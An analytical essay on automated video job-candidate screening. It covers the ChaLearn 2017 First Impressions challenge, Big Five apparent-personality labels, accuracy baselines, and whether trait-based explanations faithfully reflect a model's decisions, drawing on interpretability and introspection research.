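# Apparent personality and transcripts as reasons for a model's decision

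## Judging job candidates from short videos: the data and the 2017 challenge

Automated video screening uses a machine-learning model to score job applicants from short recordings of them. Some systems also give a reason for the score, such as a personality trait the applicant seems to have or something the applicant said. In 2017, a system that won a research competition on this task generated this reason for rejecting a woman: she was "not invited for an interview due to her low apparent agreeableness and extraversion impressions". *Explaining First Impressions* (Escalante, Kaya and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the full output, which also lists high predicted scores for her other three traits and attributes most of the impressions to her face.

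A recruiter who reads that sentence will probably think the system gave the woman a low score because it found her disagreeable and withdrawn. That may be what happened. But a model can also compute a low score directly from pixels and sound, after which a separate step looks up which traits scored low and writes them into a sentence. The recruiter would see the same words either way. One question, about how the system works, is whether the low trait scores lowered the interview score or the software attached them afterwards. Another, about hiring, is whether seeming disagreeable for fifteen seconds is a good reason to refuse someone an interview, if the traits did lower the score. Making progress on either question requires knowing what "agreeableness" and "invited" refer to in such a system, which depends on the data used to build it.

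### The Big Five and apparent personality

The trait names come from the Big Five, the dominant model in personality research, which describes a person along five dimensions. Jacques Junior, Güçlütürk and colleagues (2018), in *First Impressions*, a survey of the field, define each one by a contrast:

- Openness sets imagination, curiosity and creativity against shallowness.
- Conscientiousness sets organisation and reliability against carelessness.
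- Extraversion sets talkativeness and assertiveness against silence and reserve.
- Agreeableness sets kindness, trust and warmth against hostility and selfishness.
- Neuroticism sets anxiety and moodiness against emotional stability.

The competition data score neuroticism in reverse, as emotional stability, so that a high number is the favourable one on every trait.

Psychologists mostly measure these traits with self-report questionnaires. Apparent personality refers instead to the traits that observers attribute to a person after a brief look. Jacques Junior and colleagues express the difference in two formulas. Behaviour is a function of the person and the situation, B = f(P, S), while apparent personality also depends on the observer, A = f(P, S, O). Two observers may therefore attribute different traits to the same person in the same clip without either being mistaken.

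People form such impressions within a tenth of a second, and according to the survey, the evidence for their validity is inconclusive. Researchers therefore count a model as accurate when its output is close to the observers' ratings. If a model correctly predicts that a woman will score low on apparent agreeableness, viewers will find her disagreeable, though she may be perfectly kind.

### The First Impressions data

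The observers were crowd workers. The First Impressions data set, which the organisers first released for a 2016 competition, contains 10,000 clips averaging 15 seconds. The clips come from 3,060 YouTube videos in which one person talks to the camera in English. The speakers were making video blogs, and the organisers acknowledge that they may not have intended the footage as a video CV.

About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, labelled the clips. They did not know the people shown. They always compared two clips, and for each of five adjective pairs they picked the left person, the right person or "Don't know". The *Data description* from ChaLearn, the organisation that ran the competition, matches the adjectives to traits.

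| Who looks more… | …as opposed to | Trait |
|---|---|---|
| friendly | reserved | extraversion |
| authentic | self-interested | agreeableness |
| organised | sloppy | conscientiousness |
| comfortable | uneasy | emotional stability |
| imaginative | practical | openness |

Below these, on the same screen, came one more question: "Who would you rather invite for a job interview?"

The dataset measures each trait with a single adjective pair, whereas a validated personality test asks far more questions. Some pairs match their trait only loosely. "Friendly", for example, counts towards extraversion, though in ordinary speech it is closer to the kindness and warmth of agreeableness. When the 2017 system printed "low apparent agreeableness", the phrase meant roughly that a model predicted crowd workers would pick somebody else as the more authentic person.

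Escalante and colleagues report 321,684 comparisons. For *Person Perception Biases Exposed*, Jacques Junior, Palmero and colleagues (2020) went back to the raw votes and counted about 345,000 pairs, of which 321,684 had a definite answer on extraversion. Workers gave the fewest definite answers on openness (307,513) and the most on the interview question (323,178). So in at least 15,665 pairs, a worker chose whom to interview without deciding who was more imaginative. This is a small sign that workers did not always base the invitation on the five trait judgements alone.

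The organisers turned the votes into scores by fitting a separate Bradley-Terry-Luce model to each question. In this model, every clip has a hidden strength, and the probability that clip A beats clip B depends only on the difference between their strengths, a and b: P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)). The organisers found the strengths that made the recorded votes most probable, then rescaled them to run from 0 to 1.

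The last question on the screen produces the interview score, a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly a person should be invited to a job interview. There was no employer or vacancy, and the organisers deliberately left out anything specific to a particular job, so the score measures how favourably strangers judged a clip compared with other clips.

The scores are noisy. They reproduce test votes with an accuracy somewhat above 0.65, where chance would give 0.5. No two workers saw the same pair, so Escalante and colleagues ran a separate check in which 12 people all judged the same 100 pairs. Agreement was above chance on every trait. The entropy of the answers, which is 0 when everyone agrees and rises with disagreement, ranged from 0.72 for conscientiousness to 0.85 for openness. The same speaker can also get different scores. Two clips cut from one video have interview scores of 0.67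 and 0.46.

Despite this noise, the trait scores together account for about 91% of the variation in interview scores (coefficient of determination 0.91). Workers may have judged the traits first and chosen whom to invite on that basis. There may also have been a halo effect, in which an overall liking for someone influences every specific judgement, so that a worker who likes the person on the left clicks "left" six times. All six answers came from the same worker on the same screen, and the figure is consistent with both explanations. It describes only the workers' labels, and a model trained on them may reach its own interview score differently.

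For the 2017 competition, the organisers added transcripts made by human transcribers at Rev, a professional service. The transcripts contain about 375,000 words, or fewer than 40 per clip.

### Predict, then explain

Two competitions in 2016 asked entrants to predict only the traits. The 2017 round, which ChaLearn attached to two machine-learning conferences, had two stages. In the first, entrants predicted the interview score of clips whose labels they had not seen. In the second, they had to produce a text justifying each recommendation in terms a human could understand, and a jury of experts graded the texts. The organisers imagined a recruiter whose candidates had already passed a technical screening, and who wanted to know why a machine favoured one of them. They called the event a "coopetition" because entrants also earned credit for sharing code.

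The organisers supplied trait labels with the training clips only. ChaLearn hoped that systems would benefit from learning traits and recommendations together, and suggested that entrants could use predicted traits to explain the decisions. The 0.91 figure made this look promising, and so did recruitment practice. According to the organisers' paper, *Design of an Explainable Machine Learning Challenge for Video Interviews*, personnel departments routinely judge candidates by personality traits, so a trait name would be a reason that recruiters already understand. ChaLearn expected the transcripts to provide higher-level, contextual information that is hard to get from pixels.

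These expectations concern what an explanation might contain. The rules did not require that the trait or words an explanation cited had produced the score. A team could enter only the second stage and write explanations for another team's predictions. Shared code would let it study how the other team's model worked, but it could also write fluent, sensible reasons without examining the model.

It was also not entirely settled whose decision the text should explain. The recruiter in the organisers' scenario wants the machine's reasons. Yet Escalante and colleagues also warn against building systems that deny people interviews because of their faces, and would rather have software that explains why a biased human assessor did so. In the later journal version, *Modeling, Recognizing, and Explaining Apparent Personality from Videos*, Escalante, Kaya and colleagues go further and advise against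 pre-screening candidates with such tools at all. The difference affects how one reads the sentence about the woman, because "low apparent agreeableness" could correctly explain why crowd workers would pass her over but misdescribe how the model computed her score.

Seventy-two participants registered, but only two teams completed the explanation stage, and they tied for first place. BU-NKU, from Boğaziçi University and Namık Kemal University in Turkey, had also won the prediction stage, and its system produced the sentence about the woman. The other, TUD, was from Delft University of Technology. Escalante and colleagues take the low number as a sign that complex models are hard to explain. That is weak evidence, because the prediction stage had only four valid submissions for the prizes, so most entrants seem to have dropped out before they had anything to explain.

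### What an accuracy of 0.92 means

BU-NKU's winning accuracy on the interview score was 0.9209. To judge that number one needs to know what a system with no skill would get. The organisers print this formula:

A = 1 − (1/N) · Σ|tᵢ − pᵢ| / Σ|tᵢ − t̄|

Here pᵢ is the predicted score for clip i, tᵢ is the score from the workers' votes, t̄ is the average of those scores and N is the number of test clips. The fraction divides a system's total error by the total error of always answering with the average. For a system that does always answer with the average, the fraction is 1 and the accuracy ought to be about 0. (The 1/N seems to be a slip. Taken literally, with 2,000 test clips, it would give this same system 0.9995. The organisers elsewhere describe the measure as 1 minus the *relative* mean absolute error, which fits the formula without the 1/N.)

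*Explaining First Impressions* lists an accuracy of 0.8817 for this system in its results table. Neither reading of the formula yields that number, but 1 minus the mean absolute error would, without dividing by the error of the average. On that simpler measure, 0.8817 means that interview scores differ from their mean by 0.118 on average, which is plausible for scores that bunch around the middle of a 0-to-1 scale. The rules for the first 2016 round, on ChaLearn's *2016 Looking at People ECCV Challenge* page, also mention only a "mean accuracy" between predicted and true values. The use of the simpler measure is an inference from the published numbers, but it is hard to see what else would produce them.

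If it is right, a system can reach an accuracy of 0.8817 by giving every candidate the same score, so the scale in effect starts there. The table below converts the reported accuracies into average errors and compares each with the error of that baseline.

| System | Reported accuracy | Average error | Reduction from the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| BU-NKU | 0.9209 | 0.079 | 33% |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.9162 | 0.084 | 29% |
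| PML | 0.9157 | 0.084 | 29% |
| ROCHCI | 0.9018 | 0.098 | 17% |
| TUD | 0.8877 | 0.112 | 5% |
| Always the average | 0.8817 | 0.118 | 0% |
| FDMB | 0.8721 | 0.128 | −8% |

The winner's error was about a third lower than the error from predicting the same score for all 2,000 videos, a real but modest gain. FDMB, which took fourth place, did worse than this constant prediction. TUD, one of the two teams that explained their predictions, was only slightly more accurate than the constant.

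Escalante and colleagues found it "somewhat concerning" how well the constant guess did. They attributed this to the similar distribution of scores in the training and test clips, and noted that the average is a safe guess but fails for unusually high or low scores. Recruiters care most about the candidates with those scores. The journal version prints the same results without the row for the average, so its readers can't compare 0.9209 with that baseline. Results were similar on a simpler test, in which the researchers adapted BU-NKU's system to sort test clips into high and low interview scores. It got 77.1% right, where guessing would get about half.

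Even this may overstate the systems' performance. The organisers cut several clips from most of the source videos and spread them across the training, validation and test sets, so 84% of test clips share a source video with at least one training clip. Escalante and colleagues reply that the clips come from different moments, so pose, camera and behaviour can vary a good deal. But the speaker is normally the same person, presumably often in the same room. Interview scores also vary less within a video than across the data set. The standard deviation among clips from one video averages 0.064, while the average distance from the overall mean is 0.118. A model that recognised a speaker from training could therefore do fairly well by repeating roughly the score it had learned for her, and a sentence about her agreeableness could still appear beside that score. Measuring how much of the gain remains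 without this overlap would require a test on people who are absent from the training clips.

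## What separates a real reason from one added afterwards

The sentence about the rejected woman is easy to read and gives a reason that recruiters recognise, but both would be true even if her agreeableness score had no effect on the decision. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithful explanations, which accurately represent the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, from plausible ones, which convince people.

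An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, and vice versa. Suppose a model scored the woman low because of the beige wall behind her. "Low score due to beige wall" would be faithful, though few recruiters would accept it as a reason. "Low apparent agreeableness" would be plausible but unfaithful, which would make it a post-hoc rationalisation: a plausible reason fitted to an output afterwards that does not describe what produced it.

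In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes transparency, which means understanding how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which extracts further information from a model after its training. A post-hoc explanation can be correct, so the label alone is not a criticism. But post-hoc methods have a poor record. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) reviews those that mark which parts of an input mattered most to a prediction, and concludes that their faithfulness depends on the task and the model. Some theoretical results suggest that faithful methods of this kind may be impossible.

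Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that every explanation approximates the model's reasoning and loses information, so a strict enough critic can always find an input where the two differ. They would prefer researchers to establish how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input.

### Simplifying, omitting, lying and justifying

If every explanation leaves something out, an incomplete reason is not automatically a rationalisation. Suppose a system adds up five weighted trait scores, and a low agreeableness score pulls the total below the cut-off. The reason "low apparent agreeableness" omits the weights and the other four scores, but the low agreeableness score did lower the total.

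Leaving out a reason is harder to excuse. If the woman's voice lowered the total as much as her agreeableness score did, an explanation that mentions only agreeableness is true but incomplete. A recruiter who knows from her referees that she is kind might want to overrule the system, and would need to know that the system would have rejected her for her voice alone.

A speaker lies by saying something they believe is false in order to deceive. A program that fills trait names into a template has no belief about why the score was low, so its output can be false without being a lie. A vendor who knows the real basis and sells the template anyway may well be lying. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018), a survey of fairness in machine learning, warns that developers can construct post-hoc explanations that show no discrimination for a model that still discriminates. Lipton adds that someone might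 optimise an algorithm, "deliberately or not", to produce misleading but plausible explanations.

Justifying a decision means showing that it was right, which is different from explaining what caused it. If the job requires a driving licence and the woman has none, rejecting her is justified even if nobody checked. Researchers don't always distinguish the two. According to *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019), Biran and Cotton (2017) classify post-hoc explanations under "prediction interpretation and justification". But "due to" in the system's sentence means that the stated reason caused the decision, which can be false even if that reason justifies the decision.

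### The same sentence from three systems

A hypothetical candidate, Mira, sends a 15-second clip to three companies. Each company's system gives her an interview score of 0.47, just under the 0.50 cut-off, and prints "Not invited due to low apparent agreeableness".

The traits-only system predicts five trait scores from the clip and computes the interview score from those numbers and nothing else, a design known as a trait bottleneck. Its formula is:

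score = 0.30·A + 0.30·C + 0.10·E + 0.15·S + 0.15·O

The letters stand for agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, emotional stability and openness. Mira has 0.25 for agreeableness, 0.60 for openness and 0.55 for each of the other three, which gives 0.4675.

The add-on system computes 0.47 directly from pixels and sound. Its developers later trained a separate model to predict traits, and fitted a simple rule that guesses from the traits whether the system will invite someone (a surrogate explanation). This trait model also gives Mira 0.25 for agreeableness, her only low trait, so the program puts it in the sentence.

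The language-model system also computes 0.47 directly from the clip. It then sends a description of the clip and the word "rejected" to a language model and tells the model to write a short reason. No part of this system computes a trait score.

Recruiters at the three companies read the same sentence, so they cannot tell from it which system they have bought. Comparing the sentence with the clip does not help either, because even if Mira looks unfriendly to the recruiter, she looks equally unfriendly in all three cases.

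To find out, someone has to change Mira's agreeableness score inside the system, keep the clip and everything else the same, and recompute the decision. Suppose an engineer raises the score from 0.25 to 0.55.

| System | Score before | Score after | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traits-only | 0.47 | 0.56 | Mira gets an interview |
| Add-on | 0.47 | 0.47 | The stated reason disappears, but the rejection stands |
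| Language-model | 0.47 | 0.47 | There is no trait score to change |

In the traits-only system, the score rises by 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, which is enough to pass the cut-off. In the add-on system, only the explanation changes. The explanation's rule may now imply an invitation, which contradicts the decision it is supposed to explain.

The engineer could write an agreeableness score into the text that the language model receives. This might change the sentence it writes, but not the 0.47, which the system computed before the language model received anything. A more revealing test would be to tell the language model that Mira was invited. If it then attributes the invitation to *high* apparent agreeableness, its reason depends on the outcome it was given, since the clip is the same.

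The engineer changes the score and not the clip because a new clip would not show whether one score affects the other. If Mira smiled more in a new clip, her agreeableness and interview scores might both rise, even in the add-on system, because both models respond to smiles.

The test can miss a real reason. Suppose a system rejects anyone with low agreeableness *or* low extraversion. The woman in the 2017 example scored low on both, so raising either score alone would leave her rejected, even though either low score was enough to reject her. The engineer would have to try the changes in combination. And if the interview score does move, this shows only that the number labelled "agreeableness" mattered, not that it measures agreeableness. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that when developers call a design inherently interpretable, the claim still needs testing. Their example is attention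 mechanisms, components of a neural network that weight parts of its input, which researchers had considered interpretable until later work cast doubt on this.

The three systems also give reason to doubt an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identify, but don't endorse, in much research on faithfulness. The assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Suppose the traits-only and add-on systems agreed on every possible clip. Under the assumption, they would reason alike, and any method that explained them differently would be unfaithful. Yet changing the trait score would still change the interview score in only one of them. This difference would matter even if the two systems gave every candidate the same score, because correcting Mira's trait score would change her interview score in one system but not the other. Real systems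 will also rarely agree on every clip.

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) contrasts explanations of how a model functions with explanations of how it behaved. The developers of the add-on system could still truthfully print the second kind. If the system's past output supports it, they could write that candidates with low predicted agreeableness usually get low interview scores, and that Mira's predicted agreeableness is low. A recruiter might find that useful, but it wouldn't explain what lowered Mira's own score.

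### Workers, model and candidate

So far the sentence has been about the model. But "low apparent agreeableness" could also be a reason for other things:

- why the crowd workers who labelled the training data would pass Mira over
- why the model gave her a low score
- why she would be unsuitable for the job

Even though the model learned to judge candidates from the workers, its reasons may differ from theirs, and the candidates it rejects may not be unsuitable.

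We can't infer the model's reasons from the workers' reasons, because training rewards the model for matching the workers' scores by any method. If workers give low interview scores to people who look self-interested, the model can reproduce those scores using anything in the clips that tends to accompany that look. This is possible even though the workers' trait labels closely fit their interview labels.

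Escalante and colleagues report that women had the best chance of an invitation at ages 19 to 24 in the workers' labels, but at 25 to 32 in the predictions of the winning BU-NKU system. For men over 25, the labels and the predictions were very similar. An accurate description of the workers' preferences could therefore describe the model accurately for only some candidates.

Jacovi and Goldberg also conclude that researchers should not test faithfulness against answers that humans consider correct, because a faithful explanation has to cover the model's mistakes too. If the workers would have invited Mira and the model rejects her, even a perfect account of the workers' reasons can't explain the rejection.

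We can't infer Mira's suitability even from the traits-only system, because its agreeableness score predicts the impressions of strangers who never saw her work. An explanation that cites the score can faithfully report the system's reason, even though the reason is a bad one. The TUD team acknowledged that it had no formal proof that the features in its own entry were valid predictors of personality or interviewability, and noted that crowd workers' assessments are very different from those in formal psychological studies.

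A correct decision can also come with a false reason. Suppose Mira is unsuitable because she cannot work the required hours, but the model scored her low because of the wall behind her. The rejection would be right, but "low apparent agreeableness" would still be false as the reason for it.

### How the jury marked the explanations

The 2017 competition was a chance to check what the explanations accurately described. The organisers' jury of experts in psychological behaviour analysis, recruitment, machine learning and computer vision marked each finalist from 0 to 5 on five criteria. The questions below paraphrase ChaLearn's *2017 Looking at People CVPR/IJCNN Coopetition* page, and the marks come from Escalante and colleagues.

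| Criterion | Question to the jury | BU-NKU | TUD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Is the text understandable and in proper English? | 4.31 | 3.33 |
| Explainability | Does it give relevant explanations of the hiring decision? | 3.58 | 3.23 |
| Soundness | Is it rational, and does it seem scientific or related to cues that psychologists use? | 3.40 | 3.43 |
| Model interpretability | Does it help one understand how the predictive model functions? | 3.83 | 2.40 |
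| Creativity | How original is it? | 2.67 | 3.40 |
| Mean | | 3.56 | 3.16 |

The organisers declared a tie despite the gap in the means. The jury marked only a small sample of clips. For the validation round, the organisers sorted the clips into ten clusters by their interview and trait labels and took the clip nearest the centre of each. Judges marked clarity, explainability and soundness for each clip. They marked interpretability and creativity once per system, from the same clips and an optional video in which a team could describe its method.

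Only the interpretability criterion concerns how the model works. Mira's sentence would deserve the same marks for clarity and soundness whichever system produced it. Under the soundness criterion, explanations score higher for *seeming* scientific, which is close to a definition of plausibility. Under the explainability criterion, they are scored on relevance to the decision, but a trait can be relevant to a hiring decision without having influenced it.

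The judges were asked the right question about interpretability but had little evidence for answering it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. The finalists had to submit their code, but the published procedure includes no step in which a judge changed a trait score and recomputed. BU-NKU's interpretability score of 3.83 therefore shows that the judges felt they understood its system, though they may have been wrong.

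The gap on this criterion is odd given how the teams built their entries. BU-NKU took its sentences from a decision tree that it had trained separately from the scoring model. TUD chose simple linear models so that it could trace a score back to the underlying features, and its text drew on those models' largest coefficients. Yet TUD received 2.40. The most likely reason is that its reports were hard to read, since they were long and full of raw measurements. One gave the speaker's word count (47), the feature's typical range (0 to 90) and the speaker's resulting percentile (62nd). The marks show that a team could trace its reasons to the scoring model and get little credit for it. They do not show that the jury preferred the less faithful text, because nobody measured how faithful either team's text was.

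### Reasons people give for their own choices

Psychologists have tested whether people's fluent, detailed and confident explanations are more likely to be faithful than vague ones. They manipulated the cause of people's choices and then asked them why they made those choices.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which 52 shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair, but none mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When asked directly whether position had affected their choice, nearly all denied it.

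In another of their experiments, students watched an interview with a college teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the cold one found them irritating. These students said that the three traits had made them like him less, and denied that disliking him had affected how they judged the traits. In fact his coldness had made them judge the traits more harshly. If a halo effect also influenced the ChaLearn votes, a crowd worker who says they passed Mira over because she "looks self-interested" might likewise have seen her that way because they already disliked her.

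The experiment closest to hiring is by Nisbett and Bellows, and Nisbett and Wilson also report it. Women (128 of them, according to PsyBlog's *Our Minds Are Black Boxes*) read the file of an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had excellent academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Participants rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how much each of these five facts had influenced each rating. Varying the facts let the researchers calculate their actual influence and correlate it with the influence participants reported. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

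| Judgement | Participants' reports against true effects | Participants' reports against outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The outsiders had not read any file and only answered questions such as how a person's attractiveness would affect their liking for her. Since their guesses closely matched the participants' reports, Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on common beliefs about what influences what. Such beliefs happen to be right about intelligence, where everyone knows that good grades count. They were no help with sympathy, the closest of the four judgements to agreeableness.

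Critics disputed this. One reanalysis of the job-applicant data found that the original statistical tests were inappropriate and that participants did have some access to their own mental processes. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective, and argues that cues about what the experimenters expected could explain their results. It also objects to the comparison with outsiders. That objection has force, because participants with real insight into a widely known influence would probably agree with outsiders too. This may have happened with the intelligence ratings.

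Nisbett and Wilson allowed that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence participants were no better than the participants' reports. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, a discussion of introspection, contrasts their view with that of Ericsson and Simon (1984), who were more optimistic about verbal reports in general and considered them a rich source of data when researchers combine them with other evidence.

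A later experiment does not rely on a comparison with outsiders. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had not chosen, then asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. Including swaps they reported afterwards, they detected at most 26%.

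In the remaining trials, people explained a choice they had not made. Independent raters compared these explanations with ones for genuine choices and found no difference in emotional engagement, detail or certainty. Some participants cited features that only the face they had rejected had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness. Of the participants who noticed none of the swaps, 84% believed they would notice one. Choice blindness also occurs with tastes and smells. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010), shoppers who tasted jam or smelled tea detected no more than a third of the swaps.

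Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the experiment ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the swap but were too polite or embarrassed to mention it. Counting detections is a more serious difficulty. Johansson and colleagues concede that asking participants after each trial whether a swap had taken place would probably have revealed more detections, and that most people would have spotted the trick if told to look for one. Not every explanation was invented. Some participants explained their original choice while holding the other photograph, for example by saying "she smiled" about a solemn face. Others may have described what they liked about the face in front of them, which would be a reasonable way to interpret the question.

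In these experiments, people explained swapped choices with as much fluency, detail and confidence as choices they had really made, so these qualities are weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. The experiments don't show that people are usually wrong about their reasons, and they can't show how a machine produces its own.

Lipton remarks that humans may decide by one process and explain by another, which matters when comparing a screening system with a human recruiter. He cites reports by journalists and social scientists that attributing acceptance decisions to virtues such as "leadership" or "originality" often disguises racial or gender discrimination. A recruiter who rejects Mira for being disagreeable may be rationalising too. Unlike with a recruiter, though, an engineer can change a number inside a screening system and run Mira's case again.

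### Trust and use without faithfulness

Recruiters will not normally run that test. They read the sentence and decide how far to trust the system. All three systems print the same sentence, so any trust it adds is the same for all three, though only the traits-only system deserves it. Jacovi and Goldberg cite Kaur and colleagues (2019) as showing that even experts tend to put too much trust in the faithfulness of explanations. The two also consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation potentially the worst case when the stakes are high, as when a judge believes that it reflects how a model predicted reoffending.

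Measuring whether people make better decisions with explanations than without would not settle whether this harm is occurring. Jacovi and Goldberg show why with an invented example. A system highlights the words that supposedly led to its answer, but it really highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, so their decisions improve, even though nothing highlighted played any part in producing the answers.

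The example can also be used to argue the opposite, that an explanation's unfaithfulness may not matter if users decide better. Lipton makes a more realistic argument for this view, noting that a diagnostic model can help a doctor by pointing to similar past cases, even if this doesn't explain how the model works. In hiring, the view is most attractive when explanations are meant to advise candidates or let them contest decisions.

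Advice is the easier of the two. Suppose Mira wants to know how to do better next time, and she reads the add-on system's sentence as advice to come across as warmer. The advice works if a warmer clip would get a higher score. That may well be true even though the agreeableness score plays no part in the calculation, because smiling may raise both scores. But if poor lighting lowered both, she could practise her manner for weeks without effect. Someone can test the advice by scoring a new clip, without looking inside the system. Advice therefore needs only a correct prediction about what would change the score, which is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. If Mira's next application goes to a human recruiter, the advice may be useful as long as strangers do find her cold.

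Lipton proposes two conditions for an explanation that people can contest. It must present clear reasoning based on claims that could turn out false, and there must be some way to change the decision if they do. Mira's sentence can meet the first condition. Suppose she asks a new group of crowd workers to compare her clip with others, and they rate her agreeableness at 0.55 instead of 0.25. In the traits-only system, entering the new number raises her score to 0.56, and she gets her interview. In the add-on system, her score is still 0.47, even though she has refuted the only reason she was given. The language-model system could write her another reason.

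A company could avoid this problem by promising to invite any candidate who refutes the stated reason, whatever the score. All three companies would then interview Mira, and the stated reason would affect the outcome, at least on appeal. This is probably the best defence of unfaithful reasons, but it only helps candidates who can refute the reason they were given. Suppose the add-on system scores people low because of their accent, and one of them also seems disagreeable to strangers. A new group of workers would confirm the stated reason, the appeal would fail, and neither the candidate nor the company would learn that the accent had lowered the score.

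## Trait scores computed alongside the decision

The add-on system that rejected Mira is invented, but two teams explained interview scores on the ChaLearn data in a similar way. They fitted a simple second model that predicts the interview score from the traits, and took their reasons from it. Engineers can build this kind of surrogate explanation for any system because they only need examples of its inputs and outputs.

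A surrogate can describe a system only if the two usually give the same answer. Researchers call this agreement fidelity. It differs from accuracy, which compares a model's answers with the human labels. If a model wrongly rejects someone, a good surrogate should reject her too.

### A regression on the workers' labels

Güçlütürk, Güçlü and colleagues (2017), in *Multimodal First Impression Analysis with Deep Residual Networks*, trained neural networks to predict the five traits and the interview score from a clip's images, sound and words. The competition organisers used these networks as their baseline. According to Escalante and colleagues, the last layer has one output for each predicted score, so none of the trait or interview scores is used to compute another.

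To explain the interview score, Güçlütürk and colleagues fitted a linear regression, which multiplies each trait score by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. It fits very closely, with a coefficient of determination (R²) of 0.9058, which is the source of the 91% figure for the workers' labels. Conscientiousness has the largest coefficient, above 0.33, and extraversion the smallest, below 0.09. If a candidate is 0.10 below average on both, her conscientiousness lowers the predicted interview score by more than 0.033 and her extraversion by less than 0.009. The explanation given for each candidate's score is the two traits that contribute most to the sum.

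This regression predicts the interview scores that the crowd workers gave from the trait scores they gave. It does not use the network's output, so at best it explains the workers' choices. The network's scores often differ from theirs, since its average error is only 29% lower than if it gave everyone the same score.

According to Escalante and colleagues, the same group later tested the network itself by masking parts of the image or the sound and measuring how far the predictions moved. This shows which regions of the face and which frequency bands affect the output. It is better evidence about the network than the regression is, but recruiters would find a frequency band harder to use than a trait name.

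### The BU-NKU decision tree

The BU-NKU team fitted its surrogate to traits that its own system had predicted. Kaya, Gürpınar and Salah (2017), in *Multi-modal Score Fusion and Decision Trees for Explainable Automatic Job Candidate Screening*, describe how the system scores a clip:

- It extracts thousands of measurements from the face, the voice and the scene. The face measurements come partly from a neural network that the team had retrained to recognise emotions, and the scene measurements from an object-recognition network applied to the first frame.
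- One regression model uses the face and another uses the voice and scene. Each predicts all five traits and the interview score.
- A random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees, combines these predictions into six final scores.

To build the explanation, the software first marks each of the five final trait scores as high or low, depending on whether it is above the average in the training data. It then runs the five marks through a single decision tree, a flow chart of high-or-low questions that ends in "invite" or "do not invite". It turns the answers along the path into the sentence that explains the decision. A separate model chooses between "lady" and "gentleman".

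The woman rejected for "low apparent agreeableness and extraversion" took this path:

1. Her agreeableness was low, which put her in the half of the tree where five of the eight endpoints are rejections.
2. Her emotional stability and conscientiousness were high, so an invitation was still possible.
3. Her extraversion was low.
4. Her openness was high, and the path ended in a rejection.

In the team's conference slides, *Multimodal Fusion and Decision Trees for Automatic Explainable Job Candidate Screening*, a candidate with the same profile but *low* openness gets an invitation, so the woman would have been invited if she had seemed less imaginative. But in a rejection, the template puts every low score after "due to" and every high score after "although". Her high openness therefore appears as a point in her favour, when in the tree it counted against her. Another sentence in the output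 partly corrects this by suggesting that the combination of low agreeableness, low extraversion and high openness does not leave a "genuine impression". Even so, the main reason given is misleading about the surrogate, and whether the surrogate describes the model is a separate question.

The openness rule is odd because higher trait scores generally help. Kaya and colleagues suggest that people with this combination may come across as insincere and arrogant. The rule may also be an accident. Most clips score either high on several traits or low on several, so probably few training clips had this mixed profile, and a tree can easily fit the quirks of a small group.

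Some of the labels were also wrong. In the data, a high neuroticism score means that a person seems less neurotic, but the 2017 software still used the label "neuroticism". It therefore printed that a woman was invited "due to her high apparent agreeableness and neuroticism impression". A recruiter would take this to mean that seeming anxious had counted in her favor. In their later account, Escalante and colleagues use "non-neuroticism" instead.

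The output also attributes each impression to the face or the voice. The software credits the face if the face model's prediction for a trait falls on the same side of the average as the final score, and the voice otherwise. Kaya and colleagues justify this rule by noting that the face usually carried more weight in earlier experiments. But if the face and voice models both predict low agreeableness, the software credits the face even when the voice lowered the final score more.

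### Whether the traits influenced the score

BU-NKU's forest outputs the final trait scores alongside the interview score. If an engineer changed the final agreeableness score from low to high, the sentence would change but the interview score would stay the same, as in the add-on system.

However, traits probably did play a part one step earlier. The forest takes the regression models' predictions as its inputs. Kaya and colleagues don't list these inputs individually, but they describe the predicted traits as "high level features" for predicting the interview score. They also write that scene measurements affect the decision both directly and through the trait predictions. The forest therefore seems to have computed the interview score from early predictions of both the traits and the interview score itself, which makes the system a cross between the traits-only and add-on designs. Changing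 the early agreeableness predictions might have changed the interview score, but Kaya and colleagues don't report testing this.

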